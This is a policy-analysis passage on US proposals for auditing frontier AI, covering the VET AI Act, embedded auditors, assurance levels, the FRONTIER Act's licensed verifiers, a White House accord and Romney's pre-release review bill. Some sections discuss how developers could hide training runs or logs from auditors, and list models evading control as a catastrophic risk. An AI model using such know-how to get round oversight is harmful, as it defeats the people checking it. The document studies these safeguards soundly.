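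The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but objected to companies "grading their own homework". The institute argued that companies should not self-certify the systems that run a power grid, since nobody relies on self-certification for airplanes. It calculated that a $300,000 fine was 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue, or less than a minute's worth. It also noted that companies could leave trade secrets and confidential business information out of their reports, and officials could not tell what was missing. The institute wanted independent assessments, duties for developers as well as deployers, and coverage of all general-purpose systems more capable than GPT-4.

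The Commerce Committee's 2024 version changed the heading "Self-Certification of Compliance" to "Certification of Compliance", but companies would still have certified themselves. Other changes were more substantial. Under the 2023 text, a risk was significant only if it was severe, highly probable and long-lasting, and the institute had objected that this would exclude an unlikely but catastrophic infrastructure failure. In the new version, severe harm was enough. The committee also required the department's plan to include a mechanism for determining compliance, which could have led to outside checks.

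R Street, a free-market think tank, noted in *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill* that auditors under the VET AI Act could use the standards from the Thune–Klobuchar bill as benchmarks. But even if Congress had passed both bills, companies would not have been required to let in outside auditors.

### The lack of an agreed yardstick

R Street supported the VET AI Act while doubting that anyone can audit AI objectively. It argued that auditing an algorithm is nothing like auditing a ledger, because no measurement can establish the correct amount of privacy, safety or security. It also warned that mandatory audits could burden companies with open-ended, costly paperwork, and that officials could use the process to press developers to censor speech.

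A financial auditor can ask a bank whether a company has the $10 million it reports, but an AI auditor who fails to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model may have asked in the wrong way. Even if the auditor knew exactly how much the model helps, somebody would still have to decide how much help is acceptable.

However, many company claims are factual. Suppose a developer reports that its staff attacked a model 500 times before release and got past its safeguards three times. An auditor can check whether the staff made all 500 attempts, whether they tested the version released to the public, and whether exactly three attempts succeeded. The VET AI Act's definition of external assurance covers such checks. R Street's objection is therefore strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but much weaker against one who verifies a company's account of its own tests.

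NIST could help auditors agree on methods, but a technical guideline cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. Both questions are far from answered. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described AI assessment as an open technical and policy challenge, with little agreement about the key risks. Tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. NIST has since started grading models itself. Its new program uses exclusive data to grade performance in select areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If developers cannot obtain that data, their models are less likely to have memorized the answers, a problem Gary Marcus described to the Senate in 2023. But a NIST grade would not show whether a developer had reported its own safety tests honestly.

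R Street thought the best feature of the VET AI Act was that it "wisely does not mandate AI auditing", but it worried that a mandate might follow. It argued that NIST's standards had won acceptance because they were collaborative and voluntary, and that legal force could make them more political and less flexible. Another Commerce Department agency had recommended in March 2024 that the government require audits in some situations, and its head had spoken of "an army of auditors". R Street also thought that officials might pursue "backdoor AI regulation" without any mandate, by pressuring companies to follow supposedly voluntary advice.

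### Would the riskiest developers volunteer?

Developers have more reason to commission a voluntary audit when they expect a good report. Customers can sometimes correct for this. If nine of the ten companies selling chatbots to hospitals have passed an audit, hospitals will wonder why the tenth has not. But this works only if the buyers care about the danger. A criminal who wants help writing malicious software may prefer an unaudited model, and the victims of a biological attack may not be the developer's customers at all. Voluntary audits are therefore least useful against the catastrophic risks that prompted most of the frontier AI proposals.

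Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, endorsed the VET AI Act in 2024 as a way to verify companies' safety claims. ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organizations later wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked Congress to make audits mandatory and independent. The two positions are compatible if voluntary standards are a first step.

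Hickenlooper presented them that way. In his speech, he said the route to outside audits "starts with establishing criteria and a path to certification for third-party auditors". His office added in July that benchmarks for checking companies' claims would become more essential as Congress moved to regulate AI. This order makes sense because if Congress required audits before anyone had defined what an audit was, a company could satisfy the requirement with the three-day checklist.

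But Congress can order both in one statute, telling NIST to write the standards now and requiring audits from a fixed later date. The Future of Life Institute argued of the Thune–Klobuchar bill that if three years is long enough to develop testing standards, it is also long enough to develop a way to verify compliance independently. The VET AI Act set no date for required audits, and its advisory committee would have shut down within a year of making its recommendations.

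The bill might well have lost its support if it had set a fixed date. Capito described it as a voluntary set of guidelines that would "only help the development of systems that choose to adopt them", and did not mention a later mandate. Trade associations for the software and computer industries endorsed it, as did the Institute of Internal Auditors, which had supplied some of the wording. The Center for AI Policy also endorsed it, three months after publishing a model bill that would require permits for the most advanced systems. These groups disagreed about what Congress should eventually require, but they could support the VET AI Act without settling that disagreement.

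Even without a second step, the bill could have saved time. If Congress had passed it in December 2024, NIST's guidelines would have been due in December 2025, before the AI incidents of summer 2026 that ARI and its co-signers cited in their letter. Lawmakers who wanted mandatory audits after those incidents could have started from those guidelines.

### Committee approval and reintroduction

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the VET AI Act and the Thune–Klobuchar bill on July 31, 2024, a week after the VET AI Act was introduced. Senator John Hickenlooper's office announced in *Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee* (2024) that his bills were heading to the Senate floor for a full vote. But the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, did not report either AI bill to the Senate until December 18, sixteen days before that Congress ended. Both bills lapsed without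 a floor vote.

Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced the VET AI Act on July 31, 2025, as S. 2615. The U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) keeps the committee's amendments, and its standards are still entirely voluntary. It also still refers to the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in early June 2025. The Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito gave the same justification as in 2024, that nobody independently verifies what AI companies say about their safety work.

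The Senate sent the bill back to the Commerce Committee the same day, and LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) lists no action since. Thune, majority leader since January 2025, has more influence than any other senator over which bills reach the floor, but S. 2615 would first have to get through the committee again. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill.

Some lawmakers have meanwhile proposed compulsory audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a House bill requiring them for developers of advanced AI was among the 11 that cleared committee in summer 2026, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In October, News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) that lawmakers were still learning what AI evaluators do and where the job can go wrong. The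 VET AI Act's advisory committee and Commerce Department study would have given them some of that information.

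## Placing independent auditors inside AI companies

An embedded auditor works inside an AI company, with continuing access to its systems and staff, and can follow a model while engineers are still training it. An auditor who visits once a year sees only the models and documents that the company has ready that week. Problems are harder to hide from an embedded auditor, but it also matters more who employs the auditor and what the company must do when the auditor objects.

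The main audit plans of 2023 and 2024 would not have placed independent auditors inside AI companies. Neither the VET AI Act nor the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have required developers to let auditors in at all. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have let officials audit companies that applied for a license, but did not mention stationing anyone there. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which no member introduced, made audits a condition of its permits. A House bill in July 2026 came much closer to embedding auditors by proposing continuing outside assessment of the largest developers.

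### How an embedded auditor would work

An AI company could hire its own auditor, choose one from firms the government has licensed, or be required to accept a government employee. The United States already uses the third approach for nuclear plants and large banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors, usually at least two, at each operating power plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept examiners on site at the largest ones. The industries cover most of the cost through fees, but they pay the agency, and a bank cannot choose its examiner or replace a strict one. This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

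The auditor's access determines what an audit can find out:

| Access to | What the auditor can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether safeguards stop dangerous requests | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| The weights, or a version without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities | Whether it memorized the test questions |
| Training data and logs | Whether the questions were in the data, and whether the company tested the version it released | How staff used the model before release |
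| Internal deployments | What the company lets an unreleased model do | Why managers accepted the risk |
| Staff and management records | Who objected, and what managers decided | Anything that nobody wrote down or will talk about |

Anyone can test a public product from outside, so working inside a company helps auditors most with monitoring internal use and talking to staff. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and an engineer may mention a worry over lunch that would never appear in a report.

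Suppose the auditor learns that engineers have let an unreleased model manage part of the company's computing cluster before finishing the safety tests for that use. If the auditor may tell only the head of the safety team, the report could go no further. If the auditor reports to independent directors, they could overrule the managers involved, but directors also answer to shareholders. If the report goes to a regulator at the same time as the company, nobody at the company can soften it before the regulator sees it.

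An auditor's report helps only if someone acts on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it still hadn't resolved 31 warnings from its supervisors. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a plant's operating license sets technical limits, and an operator who exceeds one must correct the problem within a set time or shut down the reactor. Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for language models, so an AI auditor who objects will usually have to defend a judgment.

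### What an audit can establish today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding audit. Outside auditors with deep access to a developer's non-public information would verify its safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of its models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. They would assess risks ranging from cyberattacks and stolen model weights to users' addiction to AI.

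Most current assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it typically does so under a custom contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A reader of a favorable report may be unable to tell whether the company withheld an unfavorable one.

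The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company.
- AAL-3 would leave the auditor taking still less on trust, but it is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.
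- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything significant.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier AI to start at AAL-1, and the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-4 is very difficult because a company could show its auditor one set of training logs and keep another, or train a second model on a cluster the auditor doesn't know about.

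The levels do not depend on how long an auditor spends at the company. A resident auditor who sees only what the company chooses to provide could remain at AAL-1, while a visiting team with good access to logs and staff might reach AAL-2. Placing auditors inside a company therefore achieves little unless they also have access rights.

The argument for a continuing presence is that AI systems change constantly, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper proposes periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions stopped being true. Much of the automated monitoring would not need a person on site, which somewhat weakens the case for resident auditors, although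 software that detects a changed setting cannot find out why an engineer changed it.

Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably benefit from more demand for audits. Their recommendations therefore deserve careful checking, though their account of current audits is unflattering to their own field.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew on nine audit regimes from other industries to recommend who should audit advanced AI. It recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to verify. Private firms under public oversight could test models from the outside and audit companies' governance and security. The paper estimated that a jurisdiction as large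 as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety.

### Can an auditor be independent, expert and discreet?

An AI auditor that wants its contract renewed has an incentive to be lenient with the company it audits. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid the agencies to grade them, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a grade. The agencies gave their top rating to many securities that later collapsed.

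Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report without anyone lying. If the firm also helped design those controls, it is checking its own work. Desai, whose company sells AI assessments, wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

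Disclosure alone would probably not be enough, since investors could easily have found out who paid the rating agencies. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, similar to the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accountants of public companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' memo would reduce that dependence by assigning an auditor to each company.

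Strict independence rules make it harder to find good auditors. Many people who know how to examine a frontier model learned it at a company that builds such models, and a long cooling-off period would exclude them just when their knowledge is most current. The severity of the shortage depends on how many companies need auditors. Five developers with twelve resident auditors each would need only 60 people, plus replacements, while a rule covering every company that builds on a frontier model would require thousands. Audit firms can also subcontract specialized work, so one firm would not need its own experts in virology, computer security and corporate governance.

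Developers also worry about their secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and sending the weights to an auditor's office creates a second place to steal them from. An embedded auditor avoids this by running tests on the developer's own machines and leaving without a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the developer could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share, but then the auditor has to trust the summary, and probably the company that runs the system.

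Companies already open confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, so secrecy is not a good reason to refuse all access. Embedding auditors poses a particular problem, because someone who spends a year inside a lab leaves knowing which training methods work, and a competitor would pay well for that knowledge. A cooling-off period before auditors can work for a competitor would help.

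Even an honest and expert audit can do harm if people read too much into it. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Embedding auditors could make this worse, because having them on site all year sounds reassuring even if they see very little. Resident auditors may also grow friendly with the people they inspect, which is partly why bank and nuclear regulators move their inspectors every few years. A report that states its scope, its assurance level and any access the company refused would help expert readers more than it would help a hospital manager who sees only the word "audited" in a sales brochure.

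### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft would also have written existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

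Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is H.R. 9925, and its five original cosponsors include Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican.

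The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as a developer grows. To enter a higher tier, a developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test, which also count the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
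| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an outside compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

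Under the revenue tests, a company could spend $12 billion on a dangerous model, sell almost nothing, and avoid both the annual audit and the licensed verifier. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anderljung and colleagues had instead suggested a compute threshold that falls over time.

If a company's framework promises three days of biological-weapons testing for every model, the annual compliance auditor checks whether the company did that testing. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, also judges whether three days are enough.

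The compliance auditor and the licensed verifier would both have a right to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The compliance auditor might have to work on the developer's premises, without taking notes or copies. A developer could restrict the verifier's access only with reasonable rules "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limit in its report. The verifier would also examine the developer's internal use of models, not just released products. The bill does not require the verifier to station anyone inside the company, but "ongoing assessment" with this much access would allow it to.

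### Licensing the verifiers

An applicant for a license would submit its proposed tests, methods and staff qualifications to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would also have to find every part of the plan adequate.

Verifiers apply a very loose standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

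Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits. One verifier estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and approves the safeguards. Another estimates a 1 in 20 chance, an expected loss of $50 billion, and rejects them. Both might have defensible methods, and the developer could choose between the verifiers. The department could narrow the difference by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but it could not calculate the chance of an unprecedented disaster with much confidence either.

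The bill would prohibit a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. It has no such fee rule for licensed verifiers. The department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them and require them to report their funding, but the bill itself would not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one.

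The bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified failed to reach acceptable safety. The firm could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason not to be lenient, because a firm that missed a danger could lose its whole business, while one that reported it would lose at most a client. But the incentive works only if the under secretary discovers the failure, which may not happen until after an accident.

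Victims could do little to hold a careless verifier accountable. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from suits over catastrophic harm, except where willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury, and the plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without immunity, most firms might be unwilling to verify a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But protecting them from liability for ordinary negligence is a large concession.

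If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June, and large developers would have until January 2028 to retain their first compliance auditors. The largest companies would have to retain a verifier within a year after the department licensed the first one with capacity to take a client, so this duty would never begin if no firm qualified. If the department issued that license in January 2028, the deadline would be January 2029, and the first report might arrive that summer.

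### When a verifier finds a problem

A verifier would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. If a report sent on May 1 recommended longer biological tests, the developer would have until May 15 to describe its response. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether the response was adequate. By May 31 the developer would have to send that judgment to the department and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The verifier would also have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held.

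The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendation, although later regulations might, and it does not make release depend on a favorable report. A developer could answer that three days of testing are enough, file the verifier's disagreement and release the model. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but states no fine for rejecting the recommendation. The maximum daily fine is about a fifth of the daily revenue of the smallest company in the top tier.

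The exception is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which a verifier would have to refer to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The definition is broader than the phrase suggests, because it covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A cautious verifier might refer many cases, but a secretary who disliked regulation could decline to act on any of them.

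The secretary's first order could last up to 45 days. A developer could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 more days. The secretary could then issue a 90-day order and renew it as long as the danger continued. Violators could face fines of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to ten years in prison. This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

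State attorneys general who signed up would receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, so a secretary could not easily hide a warning. The attorneys general could also sue a developer that broke the bill's rules, but they could not suspend its model.

### The dispute over state law

The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's role. Tech Times reported that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

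The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date. States could not impose new obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit how they manage those risks, or reporting related incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, set rules for their own agencies, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

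The sponsors want to avoid conflicting state rules, and for audits they have a strong argument, because one thorough federal audit could easily be better than ten hurried state audits. If ten states each required a separate audit of the same model, scarce experts would spend much of their time repeating one another's work, and each extra audit would give more people access to the developer's secrets.

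This argument assumes that the federal audit takes place. The bill does not delay preemption, so states would lose their power on enactment, at least a year before the first compliance audit had to start and probably much longer before a licensed verifier reported. If the verification market failed to develop, states still could not require verification themselves. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until the federal audits were under way.

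The word "new" is also unclear, and courts might need years to settle its meaning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California could argue that these obligations are not new. A developer could reply that the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and that a ban on enforcement would have little purpose if it exempted every existing law.

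Saxena reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act faces the same January 2027 deadline as the Senate bills.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Under the accord's four layers, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

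The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn its measures into binding rules eventually. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump still opposed legislation, and Congress was at an impasse. The external auditor would report to the directors' committee, whereas a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also report to the government.

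Desai objected that the accord does not specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by paying a friendly consultant to review a few documents.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in November 2026, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier labs and let the government block risky training. This would go beyond the FRONTIER Act, which gives verifiers access to labs but does not require them to be based there.

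In December the White House published dates for the accord's promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the directors' committee by the same date. The companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before finishing the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. If the company asks, an auditor hired early could point out weak standards while they are still easy to change. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

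## The Romney bill: government review before a model is released

Most of the audit plans would produce warnings that nobody has to act on, but Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wanted a federal official to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company could use it. He and three colleagues proposed the idea in a letter in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December.

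### The April 2024 framework

Romney's cosigners were Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent. They addressed the letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and asked the public for comments by May 17. Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the letter's framework the first in Congress to deal exclusively with the extreme risks of advanced AI. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had also dealt with deepfakes and facial recognition, but the Romney group's covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

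The full text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The framework would regulate a model from the purchase of computing power to release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report large transactions and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the regulator before starting to train a frontier model, defined as one that uses more than 10^26 operations and is either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. While building the model, the developer would add safeguards against threats in those four areas and protect the model from theft. The model would need an evaluation and a license before release.

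Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form. If a model were very good at finding software flaws, a restricted license could let banks and power companies use it to repair their systems before criminals got anything similar. A regulator who could only approve or refuse a release would have to either let criminals use the model too or keep it from those companies.

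The senators did not choose the regulator. They offered four candidates:

- an interagency body similar to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign purchases of American companies;
- the Commerce Department, which already has NIST and the bureau that runs export controls;
- the Energy Department, which has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets;
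- a new agency, on the theory that frontier models do not fit any existing one.

AGORA mistakenly lists the framework as "enacted" on April 16, 2024. The senators had sent a letter, and Congress never voted on the framework.

### From a license to a power to prohibit

Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The bill kept the framework's compute threshold and its focus on weapons and cyberattacks, but weakened the framework in several places.

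| Matter | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Four candidates | A new office in the Commerce Department |
| Before training | Developer notifies the regulator | No notice |
| Before release | Developer needs a license | Developer gives notice, and an official may prohibit release |
| Limited forms of release | Licensing tiers | None |
| Threats | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
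| Models | More than 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or intended for certain dangerous fields | Similar, but only if "accessible to users in the United States" |

Because S. 5616 lets the government prohibit a release instead of requiring a license, a model can go on sale if the government does nothing. If two models arrived in the same month and the office had enough experts to examine only one, the other could be sold unexamined, whereas under a licensing system it would have to wait. The Center for AI Policy welcomed this "presumption of approval" as friendly to business in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), although the group had proposed a much stricter permit system that spring.

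Without notice before training, the office might first hear of a model when its developer was ready to sell it. By then the company would have spent most of the money and might have been using the model internally for months. The missing tiers would also make a refusal more drastic, because under the bill even a private release to ten vetted customers is deployment. A developer could perhaps offer a narrower release when asking the office to reconsider, but the bill has no procedure for approving one.

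The senators combined two of their options for a regulator. A Senate-confirmed under secretary of commerce for AI safety, with national security experience, would run an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

### From the developer's test to an appeal

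The office would have to open within 180 days of enactment. Within a year, the under secretary would have to design an evaluation, write rubrics for scoring the results and issue regulations. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) then sets out this procedure:

1. The developer runs the government's evaluation on its own model. It sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
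2. The under secretary decides whether to open a review. The bill allows a review but does not require one.
3. Reviewers score the results, ask for more material if they need it, and decide whether the developer has sufficiently reduced the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They have 90 days from the day the under secretary accepts the notice.
4. If the remaining risks to national security are too high, the under secretary may prohibit deployment. The developer must hear of this within five days of the end of the review and receive an explanation.
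5. The developer may ask for another review. The office must carry it out within 90 days and give it priority.
6. The developer may also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

The evaluation would measure how much a model raises a danger above "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. If 2 out of 100 biology graduates can write a workable plan for making a toxin with textbooks and the internet, and 8 out of 100 can do it with the model's help, the model has added six percentage points. Without this comparison, a model that only repeats what is in any library would look dangerous. The bill does not settle whether six points is too many, so the under secretary would have to decide that in the rubrics.

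Because the baseline excludes every covered model, a developer could not defend its own model by showing that a competitor's covered model gives the same help. But the baseline includes models below the compute threshold, so it rises as they improve, and a new covered model then appears to add less. The office could approve a model that helps a quarter of graduates because a smaller, unregulated model already helps a fifth of them.

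The bill's standard for prohibiting a model does not mention the baseline. The under secretary only has to find "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and so could in principle prohibit a model that adds little to the baseline. The bill does not provide for judicial review, so a developer would probably contest a prohibition in court under the general law on federal agencies.

#### How long a refusal could last

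Two reviews and an appeal could take 280 days (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90) if every official uses all the time allowed. If the under secretary accepts a developer's notice on January 1, 2027, the first review ends on April 1 and the refusal arrives on April 6. If the developer asks for another review the same day, it ends on July 5 and the second refusal arrives on July 10. An immediate appeal to the secretary could last until October 8.

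A developer that appealed straight after the first refusal could have a final answer in 185 days, because the bill does not require a second review before an appeal. However, a developer would probably need weeks between the stages to improve its safeguards. The review period starts only when the under secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it, so an overworked office could leave notices waiting or return them as incomplete.

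#### Reports from data centers

The bill would also require owners to report any data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a center would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at full capacity, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent.

The threshold therefore applies to facilities where a company could train a covered model in a few weeks. A center with half the capacity would not have to report, though it could do the same work in about two months at 40 percent utilization. The reports would give only the facility's location and its owner's name, so officials could not tell from them whether anyone was training a frontier model there.

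#### Fines, prison and money

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Any other violation of the bill, such as skipping the evaluation, could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The fine alone might not deter a large company. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and the developer releases it 90 days early without telling the office. The developer would earn $450 million in that time and pay at most $90 million in fines. The attorney general could ask a federal court to order the company to comply, which would probably worry it more than the fine. The prison term would not apply, because nobody had prohibited the model.

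The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

### Gaps in the drafting

The bill does not clearly require a developer to wait for the government to finish its review before releasing a model. The developer must evaluate the model before deployment and notify the office, but the only ban on release applies to a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. Read literally, the bill would let a company that had evaluated its model release it the day after sending the notice, with up to 90 days of review still ahead.

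If the prohibition came in the third month, a company that ran the model on its own servers would have to cut off its customers, because continued access would count as deployment. But nobody could recall a model that people had already downloaded, a problem that open-weight models create for every plan of this kind.

The sponsors almost certainly expected developers to wait, since a review before deployment makes little sense otherwise. One more sentence in the bill would have made this explicit. The bill lets the secretary of commerce set timelines by regulation, and a rule requiring notice 95 days before release would mostly solve the problem. But the secretary would not have to write one, and a developer could argue that the power to set notice deadlines does not include the power to ban releases in the meantime.

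The office would also have little role after a release. It could open a review only after receiving notice of a planned deployment or a request to reconsider a refusal. If researchers discovered six months after a model's release that it gives useful advice on nerve agents, the under secretary would have no clear way under the bill to withdraw the model. The bill also doesn't explain how much a developer can change a model before the new version needs its own notice.

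#### Use inside the company

Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it gives someone access "outside the custody of the developer". The developer's own engineers can therefore use the model without any review, even to write the company's software or run its computers. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025 has the same limit.

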